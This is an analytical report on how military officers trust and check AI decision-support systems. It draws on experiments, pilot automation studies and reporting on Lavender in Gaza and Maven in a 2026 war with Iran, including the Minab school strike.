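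In a 2005 review, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, blamed the Patriot accidents on a series of human and technical failures, including unsuitable displays, software and operating rules. If the screen doesn't show that an identification is doubtful, an operator may approve it without being unusually trusting. The most direct way to test the effect of service culture would be to give Army and Navy crews the same simulator, instructions and time to decide. Retraining half of each group would then show how much of any difference a change in procedures could remove.

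### Intelligence, protection and strikes

The evidence on task is better because Lushenko varied it at random within one group of officers. Mean trust was 0.66 for systems that protect forces and 0.68 for intelligence systems, a difference well within the margin of error. The difference between intelligence and strike systems is more reliable, but maximum precision had a larger effect, so officers could trust a very precise strike system more than a mediocre intelligence system.

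One officer told Lushenko, "I also trust it more for operations other than strikes, like humanitarian relief." Lushenko cites studies in which citizens and security analysts also preferred non-lethal uses of AI.

The conjoint experiment did not include a supply system or a tool that drafts courses of action, so this ranking doesn't show how far officers would trust AI for logistics or planning. Lushenko sensibly recommends more testing of decision-support software for intelligence and logistics. The nearest evidence on planning comes from the other war college experiment, which found lower trust in AI that makes strategy or helps people make it, but officers may well feel differently about software that schedules a convoy.

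It is also unclear what makes a strike different. A strike kills people and is irreversible, whereas an analyst can usually check an intelligence report before anyone acts on it. An officer who expected both systems to make errors equally often would therefore have good reason to be more careful with the strike system. In the Israeli experiments, too, the preference for human intelligence was strongest when a strike would harm many civilians. The stakes may therefore matter more than the type of task. Supply software that sends ammunition to the wrong unit can get soldiers killed, and an intelligence report can lead directly to a strike. A useful experiment would vary the task and the harm from a mistake separately, so that some supply errors were deadly and some intelligence errors were trivial.

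### Physical systems and advisory software

Lushenko also suggests that military personnel distinguish between "autonomy in motion", meaning machines such as drones that act in the physical world, and "autonomy at rest", meaning software that analyses and advises. Lushenko cites *The political viability of AI on the battlefield* (Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer, 2025) for these terms. That paper's three experiments used a representative sample of the American public, not officers. They varied how much control a person or a machine had, and measured two kinds of trust and how much people blamed a drone operator for a mistake that killed civilians.

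Greater machine autonomy had little effect on the public's trust in a system's reliability, but it reduced interpersonal trust, the kind that people place in one another. It also reduced the blame that respondents placed on the operator. These results don't show whether people trust advisory software more than drones. They do suggest a reason why autonomy lowered the war college officers' trust by 0.09. The officers gave a single rating, which may have combined both kinds of trust. If they weighted the two equally and autonomy left their belief in the system's reliability unchanged, then

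0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × (−0.18) = −0.09

so interpersonal trust would have fallen by 0.18. Officers who reacted in this way would not change their minds on seeing better test results. The air-strike controllers who wanted a pilot in danger alongside them may have felt something similar. But officers know more than the public about how weapons fail, and autonomy may have lowered their trust in reliability too. Asking them about the two kinds of trust separately would settle the matter.

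The results on blame may not apply to decision support. When a drone chooses its own target, observers can reasonably hold its operator less responsible, but an officer who accepts a recommendation has made the decision and may expect to be held responsible for it. Officers could therefore be more careful with advisory software than with an autonomous machine, even if they think the software is less dangerous.

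### How strong the evidence is

| Factor | Best evidence | How researchers compared | Size of the difference | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank, from major to colonel | Lushenko's conjoint experiment | Within one study | "Limited", with no estimate in the text | Fairly low, as the sample was small and the range of ranks narrow |
| Rank, from cadet to colonel | Lushenko and Sparrow's cadets and Lushenko's war college officers | Across studies | No comparable figures | Low |
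| Service branch | Patriot and Aegis, in Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita | Across two systems and two wars | Unknown | Very low for culture, moderate for procedures and training |
| Intelligence or strikes | Lushenko's conjoint experiment | Within one study | 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1 | Moderate |
| Strategy made by AI or an unspecified level of command | Lushenko's five-scenario experiment | Within one study | 18.8% lower trust for strategy | Fairly low, because each group was small |
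| Danger to friendly troops | Macdonald and Schneider | Within one study | Clear preference for crewed aircraft | Moderate for drones in 2014–15, low for AI |
| Physical system or advisory software | Zwald and colleagues, on the American public | No direct comparison | Unknown | Very low |

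## Do experience, explanations and training improve officers' reliance on AI?

Experience, explanations and training can all change how people use machine advice, but most of the evidence comes from students and from pilots using a narrow kind of automation. In the most useful experiment, a short explanation cut the share of wrong recommendations that students accepted from 54% to 19%, but adding one more detail to the explanation undid most of that gain.

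An intervention can make people follow advice more often or make them better at telling good advice from bad. Armed forces have reason to want better judgement, but it is easier to aim for getting people to follow advice more often. CSET's *Trusted Partners* notes that defence researchers have put less effort into studying trust between people and machines than into features, such as explainability, meant to build trust into the system.

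### Fighter pilots and the system that takes over

The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) takes control of an F-16 when the aircraft is about to hit the ground, usually because the pilot is disoriented or has passed out. It levels the wings, pulls up hard and hands control back. Auto-GCAS automates this one narrow task and does not advise on command decisions, so the pilot has no recommendation to weigh and can only decide beforehand whether to leave the system switched on.

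Engineers began developing the Air Force's collision avoidance system in 1983, and pilots fiercely resisted it even though it could save their lives, according to the slides in ASASI's *Distrust of Automation* (2021). In *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (2015), Lyons, Ho and colleagues interviewed fifteen test pilots at Edwards Air Force Base, who said they had come to accept the system mainly because it did not interrupt them needlessly.

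The developers had measured when pilots would consider an intervention needless. Pilots flew towards the ground, pulled up when they reached the limit of their comfort, and rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they meant to. The developers then set the system to act after the point when a pilot would normally have pulled up, but before the last point when the aircraft could still clear the ground. They call the time between those two points the "nuisance budget".

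The test pilots also valued the system's reliability, since its designers expected it to prevent up to 98% of crashes like those in the past. They liked the familiar pull-up manoeuvre and the two arrows on the display that move together as the system gets ready to act. These interviews can't show how much each feature contributed. Test pilots had also seen the system work many times, which most pilots never will.

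For *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*, Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017) interviewed ordinary F-16 pilots in the first year of a longer study. By then, pilots could hear about the system's successes. Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFOSR study evaluates trust in autonomous systems* mentions the first F-16 the system saved, in Syria, and Air Force Reserve Command later counted four pilots saved in training and combat.

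Such stories probably persuade pilots more than they should. A count of lives saved leaves out failures and needless interventions. Even if the system had worked in all four of the emergencies it had faced, its true success rate could be as low as 47%, because a system with that rate would succeed four times in a row about 5% of the time (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05). The test programme is much stronger evidence.

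More trust could also do harm. Lyons and colleagues warn that pilots who believe the system will always save them may fly more recklessly, or use the arrows to judge how low they can go. They don't report that any pilot did this. Flight recorders could show whether pilots fly closer to the ground once they have the system, which would be better evidence of over-reliance than an interview.

### What experience can teach

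A later study led by Lyons comes closer to testing whether experience helps people tell reliable systems from unreliable ones. Fighter pilots worked with several drones in realistic scenarios, and one drone was unreliable. PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* reports that the pilots distinguished it from the others, and the researchers found no evidence that its failures lowered the pilots' opinion of the reliable drones. The unreliable drone took more mental effort to work with. Lyons cautions that this is a single study and that others need to repeat it.

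Trust may also keep changing long after people first use a system. Wang et al. (2025) reviewed more than 200 hours of test flights between 2021 and 2023 by an aircraft that can fly with or without a pilot. They argue that static models of trust don't capture how it forms, lasts and declines.

An officer can learn from experience only by finding out whether the advice was right, and needs to do so many times. To be 95% sure that a tool errs less than 5% of the time, an officer would have to see 59 correct recommendations in a row, because

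0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.05

An operator identifying aircraft in a simulator could see 59 in an afternoon, but a planner might not see 59 plans carried out in a whole career. The planner would also rarely know whether a plan failed because the software was wrong or because the enemy was lucky. Experience with a planning tool may therefore make officers comfortable with it without teaching them when it is wrong.

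### How much an agent should explain

In the 2010s the Army Research Laboratory ran several experiments on how much of its reasoning a software agent should show. The experiments predate today's language models, but they measured behaviour as well as trust.

*Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) reports two experiments, each with 60 people recruited through a Florida university. The participants were about 21 on average and were not soldiers. Each supervised a simulated convoy of three vehicles, watched camera feeds for threats and answered questions from headquarters. An agent called RoboLeader suggested 18 route changes, 12 of them right and 6 wrong. Map symbols and messages from headquarters gave participants enough information to tell the right suggestions from the wrong ones.

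The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three versions of the agent. The first only recommended a change. The second added a reason, such as a possible roadside bomb. The third also said how many hours ago it had received that information. In the first experiment, participants knew only about hazards on their current route. In the second, they could also see hazards on the alternative route, and the agent's longer explanations covered both routes and how it had weighed each hazard.

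The percentages below are calculated from the average number of mistakes in each group of 20.

| Experiment and explanation | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | All advice accepted | Correct decisions out of 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First: none | 93% | 54% | 80% | 14.1 |
| First: reason | 91% | 19% | 67% | 15.7 |
| First: reason and age of report | 94% | 44% | 77% | 14.7 |
| Second: none | 69% | 17% | 51% | 13.2 |
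| Second: reasons | 68% | 15% | 51% | 13.3 |
| Second: reasons and age of report | 74% | 25% | 58% | 13.4 |

In the first experiment, the explanation made participants follow the agent less often but use it better. They rejected most of the wrong advice and still accepted nearly all of the right advice. Measuring only how often they followed the agent would have suggested that the explanation had backfired.

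Trust ratings would have been just as misleading. On a scale from 12 to 84, average trust was 58.6 with no explanation, 54.4 with a reason, and 61.6 with both a reason and the age of the report. The group given only a reason made the best decisions but trusted the agent least. Only the difference between 54.4 and 61.6 was statistically significant. The ratings are also a little doubtful, because the combined scores for trust and usability don't equal the sum of the separate scores in this experiment, though they do in the second.

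### When more information stopped helping

Wright and colleagues added the age of the report to encourage participants to judge the quality of the information, but participants who saw it accepted more than twice as many wrong recommendations as those who saw only the reason. The messages were barely longer, so reading time is an unlikely cause. Wright and colleagues think the age was ambiguous. A six-hour-old report of a bomb might be out of date or still true, and participants who couldn't decide which seem to have left the decision to the agent.

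Each group had 20 people, so the exact size of the setback is uncertain. In the second experiment, the age of the report was again associated with more wrong acceptances, but the difference was not statistically significant. A designer could reasonably conclude that a short reason can help and that each further detail needs to be tested separately.

The agent's reasons made almost no difference in the second experiment, although participants who received them took about 12.5 seconds to decide, compared with 10.9 seconds for those who did not. Perhaps participants learned little from the agent because they could already see the hazards on both routes.

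Wright and colleagues suggest that giving people more information about their surroundings can offset some of the harm from a confusing explanation. That is true of over-reliance, since participants in the second experiment, who had this extra information, accepted far fewer wrong recommendations than those in the first, but they also rejected far more right ones. Without explanations, they rejected an average of 3.75 of the 12 right recommendations, compared with 0.85 in the first experiment, and they made fewer correct decisions overall. The extra information apparently made them more sceptical of all advice. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers recruited the two groups separately and choosing between two hazardous routes was probably harder.

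Explanations also had mixed results in other Army experiments. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016), participants directed a mixed group of unmanned vehicles. According to Wright and colleagues, seeing the agent's reasoning helped participants without adding to their workload. In a later study, described in the U.S. Army's *When it comes to robots, reliability may matter more than reasoning*, explanations raised trust in a robot only when it was collecting or filtering information. Wright said this might reduce some of the effects of unreliable automation. But higher trust in an unreliable robot could be a mistake.

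Applying these results to language models is risky. RoboLeader's reasons were short and factual, and participants could check them against messages from headquarters. CSET warns that a language model can invent a justification for its answer, which can make users more likely to accept a wrong recommendation. A fluent paragraph about why a plan will work gives a staff officer much less to check than a report of a bomb on a particular road. The source information in the Israeli strike experiments may have carried a similar risk.

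### Training people to question advice

A doctoral dissertation on automation bias in military cyber intelligence tested three ways of making people think harder about AI output. The 156 participants either questioned the AI's conclusion as an opponent would, came up with alternative scenarios, used an aid for reasoning about probabilities, or, in the control group, did none of these. Questioning worked best, raising decision accuracy by 13 percentage points over the control group, and it helped more when the evidence was ambiguous.

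Accuracy is the right thing to measure because simply rejecting everything would not have improved it. The effect is surprisingly large. At 1.3 standard deviations, it would put the average participant who questioned the AI ahead of about 90% of the control group. But each group had only about 39 people, and it is unclear from the dissertation's abstract whether they were serving analysts. An independent team should repeat the experiment with serving analysts before a staff college builds a course on it.

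Questioning recommendations also takes time. *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft* (2026) points out that fighter pilots have to divide their attention between watching the automation and their other tasks. Unlike a staff officer with three hours, a battle manager with three minutes has to choose which recommendations to question. Good training would therefore teach officers where a particular tool tends to fail.

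*Bias Vs. Bots* goes further than a checklist by proposing a training framework for officers, based on a fictional operation in which an adversary disrupts and distorts the information that leaders receive. The scenario is sensible because an enemy who knows which software a staff uses will try to mislead it. But the framework is only a course design, so it provides no evidence on whether officers who take the course make better decisions.

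To find out whether the training improves officers' reliance on AI, a college could train half of its students first and test everyone on the same mix of good and bad recommendations before training the other half. A second test several months later would show whether the effect lasts. The West Point comparison can't replace such a trial because it involved no training.

### Examinations and certificates

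CSET recommends that armed forces train the people who operate AI decision-support systems and require those involved in lethal operations to pass qualifying examinations. It also recommends certifying units regularly, making an officer in each unit responsible for AI safety, and recording software faults and users' mistakes.

Kahn and colleagues found that cadets and civilians who knew more about AI were not measurably less likely than their peers to follow wrong advice. An officer could probably pass a written exam on automation bias and still approve a bad target, so the evidence supports an examination only if it tests what people do.

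A practical examination would plant errors among sound recommendations and count how many the candidate catches. It would need a good many of them. Suppose a strong operator catches 90% of errors, a weak one catches 60%, and the pass mark is 80%:

| Planted errors | Errors to catch | Strong operators who pass | Weak operators who pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 92% | 34% |
| 10 | 8 | 93% | 17% |
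| 20 | 16 | 96% | 5% |

A third of the weak operators would pass a test that included five errors. Examiners would also have to set a minimum score on the good advice, or a candidate could pass by rejecting all the advice.

The reason to repeat the test is that the software and the conditions in which it is used change. CSET notes that AI systems often fail in conditions unlike those in their training data. A crew that has learned a tool's weaknesses may have to learn them again after an update or a move to another region. The research on pilots and students doesn't show how quickly such skill fades, so how often to recertify is a matter of judgment. The records of faults and mistakes that CSET proposes could help to set the interval, if units also record how many recommendations they handled without trouble.

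### The Air Force's plans for AI agents

The US Air Force now wants its people to work with AI agents, which can carry out a series of tasks with little supervision. Tucker (2026) reports in *Will airmen trust AI?* that the service will need new doctrine, training and permissions to make leaders and operators comfortable with agents. Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary, thinks simulations and exercises will be key to building trust between operators and the drones meant to fly alongside crewed fighters.

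Companies that sell to the armed forces also talk of building trust. *‘It’s not science fiction’* (Barrett, 2026) reports that Michael Hiatt, chief technology officer of the counter-drone company Epirus, said on a conference panel that trust is crucial when airmen have only seconds to react to a swarm. Hiatt wants people to start inside the decision loop and eventually move outside it. That may be reasonable for shooting down drones, a narrow task that engineers can test thousands of times, much as they did with Auto-GCAS, but the argument is much weaker for trusting an agent that plans an operation.

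Comfort is useful if the tool is good. Suppose a programme makes operators accept an extra *d* percentage points of all recommendations, right and wrong alike, and that a share *r* of the recommendations are right. The change in correct decisions is

*r* × *d* − (1 − *r*) × *d* = (2*r* − 1) × *d*

If the agent is right 90% of the time, officers who accept all its recommendations, right or wrong, 10 percentage points more often will make 8 more correct decisions in every 100. If jamming or deception reduces its accuracy to 40%, they will make 2 more mistakes in every 100. This calculation treats all errors as equally serious, so it understates the danger when a wrong approval kills someone and a wrong refusal only causes a delay.

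Simulators could help operators notice such a drop, because instructors can make an agent fail on purpose and tell the crew afterwards what they missed. The Air Force could then extend permissions only to crews who catch the failures, rather than to any crew that says it trusts the agent.

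## Do survey answers and test results predict what officers do in war?

Survey answers and test results are probably a poor guide to how carefully officers check AI advice in war, because their commanders decide how much checking to require. No published study has compared officers' answers with what the same officers later did in combat, so the evidence comes from press reports and official statements. The clearest mismatch is in Israel, where military personnel in experiments were less willing to approve strikes when the intelligence came from AI, but intelligence personnel have described approving targets from an AI system in about 20 seconds.

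### The Lavender reports

The journalist Yuval Abraham published the 20-second figure in April 2024 in +972 Magazine and its sister publication Local Call, which, according to Fortune (2024), also shared their accounts with the Guardian. The system, Lavender, scores Palestinians in Gaza by how likely they are to belong to a militant group. The central passage, reproduced in Longreads (2024), reports that early in the war the army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists and did not require them to examine the intelligence behind each name. One source said that staff often served as a "rubber stamp" and spent about 20 seconds on each target, just to make sure the target was male. A source called B., who may be the same person, said in a passage quoted by Common Dreams that staff had done checks at first, but that verification took "just a few seconds".

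+972 also put Lavender's error rate at 10%, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024). The Israeli military replied that the data was only advisory and that people made the key decisions. Both accounts can be true, because an officer who approves a name after 20 seconds has still made the decision.

A December 2024 Washington Post investigation, republished by the NZ Herald, gave a more varied account. It drew on interviews with more than a dozen people, who said that vetting a recommended target took from three minutes to five hours. At the start of the war, the military reduced the number of pieces of human intelligence needed to confirm a Lavender prediction from two to one. One soldier said that poorly trained troops sometimes attacked people without confirming the prediction, and another person said that at times staff had to confirm only that the target was male. The military told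 the Post that its AI tools had reduced civilian harm and made targeting more accurate. An intelligence official said that an officer has to sign off on every recommendation.

Kahn and colleagues cite the Post's article to argue that reports of decisions made within seconds were "likely incorrect" and that Lavender's use reflected the confidence levels commanders accepted. The article supports the point about commanders well, but it does not disprove the reports of short reviews, because checking that a target is male takes only seconds. Review times probably varied between units and during the war.

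No published figures show how common the short reviews were. The journalists' sources were mostly anonymous, and people with misgivings may have been more willing to talk. The military, for its part, has an incentive to understate how often short reviews happened.

### How cautious people could approve targets quickly

The experiments and the reports could both be right, because participants in the experiments decided for themselves how sure they had to be, while commanders set that standard in Gaza. If the commanders had accepted a list that was wrong 10% of the time, an officer who approved every name on it was carrying out their policy, and the approvals are weak evidence of how much that officer trusted Lavender.

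Senior commanders may not have known when they were relying on AI. A former official told the Post that intelligence reports to senior leaders did not distinguish AI findings from those of human analysts. Participants in the experiments knew the source, so they could be warier of the AI, but a commander who was equally wary would not have known which findings to doubt.

The number of targets also limits how long anyone can spend on each. The Israeli military announced on 2 November 2023 that the Gospel, another AI system, had helped it bomb 12,000 targets in Gaza, or about 460 a day since 7 October. The Post reports that about 300 soldiers staffed the targeting centre around the clock. If each of them spent eight hours a day on vetting, the time available for each target was

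300 × 8 / 460 ≈ 5.2 hours

If only ten senior officers gave the final approval, though, they had about ten minutes per target. Lack of time could therefore explain a hurried final signature better than it explains a 20-second review by an analyst. The estimate is rough because some of the 300 soldiers had other duties and analysts also had to vet targets that nobody attacked.

Refusing a recommendation can also cost an officer something in war that it does not cost in a questionnaire. In the earlier rule for approving a strike, the chance that the target was genuine (*p*) had to exceed the ratio of civilian harm to the target's value (*H* / *V*). If refusing also has a personal cost (*C*), such as a commander's displeasure, the officer approves when

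*p* > (*H* − *C*) / *V*

An officer who needs to be 85% sure will reject an AI recommendation to strike that seems 80% likely to be right. If refusing carries a penalty equivalent to a tenth of the target's value, the officer needs to be only 75% sure and approves the same strike, even though the officer's trust in the AI has not changed.

Scepticism about AI may have damaged careers in Israeli intelligence. Three people told the Post that Unit 8200, the signals intelligence division, had removed several leaders considered resistant to AI. Subordinates could have learned from this which opinions were welcome, although it does not show that anyone suffered for rejecting a target.

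### Maven in the war with Iran

American officials have confirmed that AI played a large part in the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. In *Written Statement for the Record*, Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a House subcommittee that the Maven Smart System and a related data platform had enabled US forces to strike more than 13,000 targets. Stanley said that the software had cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds", and also reported that the time needed to synchronize targeting in the region had fallen from weeks to hours. These figures presumably cover different steps, and neither measures how long a person spent checking a target.

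The 13,000 figure is also hard to interpret. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, the White House gave the same number for all targets US forces struck in the first 38 days. Stanley therefore seems to credit the software with some part in nearly every strike, and that part could be anything from proposing the target to displaying it on a map. The Decoder cites earlier reports that Anthropic's Claude model, running inside Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day.

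Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command, said in a video statement quoted by Newswav that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot. To judge how well that safeguard works, outsiders would need to know how many recommendations officers rejected and how long they spent on each one. The Pentagon has not published either figure, but it can probably obtain both. In a demonstration described by KTVZ, Maven moved potential targets through a workflow for military leaders, and software of that kind usually records when a user approves each step.

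On 16 September 2026, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission discussed human checking at its Washington hearing, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the witnesses, who came from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, two policy institutes and a university ethics centre, warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions. *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* (Dorsey and Bo, 2025) made a similar argument from the reports about Israel. The concern is reasonable, but none of the witnesses came from Central Command or from Palantir, which makes Maven, the organisations likely to have data on how people used it.

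### The Minab school strike

On the first day of the war, a strike on an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, killed at least 120 children. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that, according to a preliminary military finding, Central Command officers had created the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data. The school building had once been part of the Iranian base next to it. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* added that the base had probably been on a target list for years, and that the military mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets.

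Pentagon investigators later identified over-reliance on AI as one of several causes of the strike on an Iranian primary school, along with flawed intelligence and outdated images, according to American reporting relayed by 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026). An analyst had noticed by 2019 that the site had changed, but recorded this in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database. Officials said some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in it.

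The public learned of these findings from officials rather than from a published inquiry. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (2026) relays an October Bloomberg story that the Pentagon would withhold its internal report until after the midterm elections. The public accounts don't establish that Maven proposed the school as a target.

If the officials are right, some staff mistakenly thought the software was checking the age of the intelligence, so they were reassured when it gave no warning. A trust rating would not reveal this mistake, because an officer can judge correctly how accurately a system finds targets but still misunderstand what else it checks. The West Point experiment could not have detected the mistake either, because it did not test errors of omission.

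### Which way the studies are likely to err

The studies share several weaknesses, which don't all push the results in the same direction.

No lives were at stake in any of the experiments. This probably makes participants look more cautious in simulated strike decisions than they would be in war, because they can refuse to strike without leaving an enemy free to attack or having to explain themselves to a commander. In simple identification tasks, participants may instead be less careful about checking the AI's advice, and would then accept more wrong answers than an officer whose mistake could kill someone.

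Most participants were volunteers, who may be more conscientious than their colleagues, so tests probably underestimate how often officers follow wrong advice. Suppose the 293 invited cadets who did not complete the West Point survey would have followed wrong AI advice as often as the young civilians (18.2%), and not as rarely as the 236 who did complete it (8.3%). The rate for all the invited cadets would then be

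(236 × 8.3% + 293 × 18.2%) / 529 ≈ 14%

which is much higher but still below the civilian rate. In attitude surveys the likely bias is different, because people who are interested in AI may be readier to answer questions about it, and this would raise the average level of trust.

Officers may also give the answers their superiors would approve of. *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI* (Lee, 2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators the military had put AI at the forefront and had to stay ahead. Cooper said that humans make the final decisions. An officer who repeated both statements would express trust in AI under human control, which is roughly what the war college officers did in 2023. The pressure to conform probably raises both stated trust in AI and stated support for human control. It should affect the aircraft task less, because there is no officially approved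 answer to whether a picture shows a friendly aircraft.

Researchers can reduce this bias with a list experiment. Half of the officers see four harmless statements, and the other half also see a sensitive one, such as "I would rather my unit did not use AI for targeting". Officers report only how many statements they agree with, so nobody learns who agreed with the sensitive one. If the first group agrees with 1.9 statements on average and the second with 2.2, the difference of 0.3 means that about 30% of officers agree with the sensitive statement. The method needs a large sample. With 1,000 officers and a typical spread of answers, the margin of error would be about 12 percentage points, so a war college class of 100 is far too small.

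Most studies tested individuals, but staffs make many wartime decisions together, so the results could overstate or understate how often wrong recommendations would be accepted in war. If two officers must both approve a recommendation, and each independently accepts 8.3% of wrong ones, as the cadets did, both will accept a wrong one 0.7% of the time (0.083²). But if each relaxes because the other is also checking, and accepts 30%, the pair will let through 9% (0.3²), slightly more than one careful officer. Reviewers' judgments are also linked when they all use the same outdated database. An official told CNN, in a report carried by Egypt Independent, that the failures in the Minab case went back years and involved multiple layers of potential missteps.

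Finally, cadets are an imperfect substitute for commanders. A cadet may lack the confidence to overrule an adviser that a colonel would challenge, which would make commanders look more compliant than they are. However, the cadets could see the aircraft themselves, while a commander often sees only a summary prepared by others. The Post reports that individual Israeli analysts could open the information behind a prediction, while senior commanders did not learn whether an algorithm had produced it. The cadets' task was therefore closer to an analyst's job, and their low error rate probably overstates how well commanders catch mistakes. The war college officers are closer to commanders in rank, but they only rated descriptions of systems.

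### Old data and new models

Most of the data on officers come from 2022 to 2025, and the systems in the studies were imaginary or very simple. The strongest models of late 2026 are far more capable than anything these participants had used. Officers are also much more familiar with AI now. Stanley reported in May 2026 that GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for commercial AI models, had more than 1.2 million users and over 60,000 deployed AI agents. An officer who rated "AI" in 2023 probably pictured something quite different from what the same officer would picture today.

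Some of the earlier caution was justified. In Pentagon data from 2024, cited by Military Times, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Its accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. These figures are out of date, but the table below uses the analysts' 84% to illustrate how the value of caution changes as the AI adviser improves. It assumes that the adviser's errors are independent of the analyst's and that they are choosing between two answers.

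| AI adviser's accuracy | How often the AI is right when they disagree | Effect of always following it, compared with ignoring it |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 22% | 240 more mistakes per 1,000 decisions |
| 84% | 50% | No difference |
| 95% | 78% | 110 fewer mistakes per 1,000 decisions |
| 99% | 95% | 150 fewer mistakes per 1,000 decisions |

An analyst would be right to ignore the least accurate adviser, but ignoring one that was 95% accurate would cause 110 avoidable mistakes in every 1,000 decisions. A 2023 experiment found officers reluctant to follow AI. That reluctance may therefore have been good judgment at the time but may cause avoidable mistakes now.

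Armed forces already tell people to defer to some machines. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, gives the example of US Navy F/A-18 pilots, who keep their hands off the control stick during catapult launches from aircraft carriers. The flight computer sets the angle needed to clear the deck, and a pilot who tries to correct it makes a crash more likely. The flight manual instructs pilots to stay out of the loop but monitor the launch closely. The Navy can be this firm because launching is a narrow task it has repeated many times. A model that chooses targets is used in more varied conditions, against an enemy who is trying to deceive it.

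The errors of better models may also be harder to catch, because they may be rarer and more plausible. The cadets' low error rate could therefore overstate how well officers would handle today's systems, even with the same training.

A more capable model still depends on the information it receives. With access to the 2019 note about the Minab site, it might well have detected the conflict with the target list, but it could not have found the note if it could read only the main database. When officers decide how far to rely on a system, its general ability therefore matters less than its accuracy on the specific task with the data available to it. Researchers could test whether officers make this distinction by giving them a strong current model, cutting it off from one important source in some trials, and seeing whether they check its recommendations more carefully in those trials.
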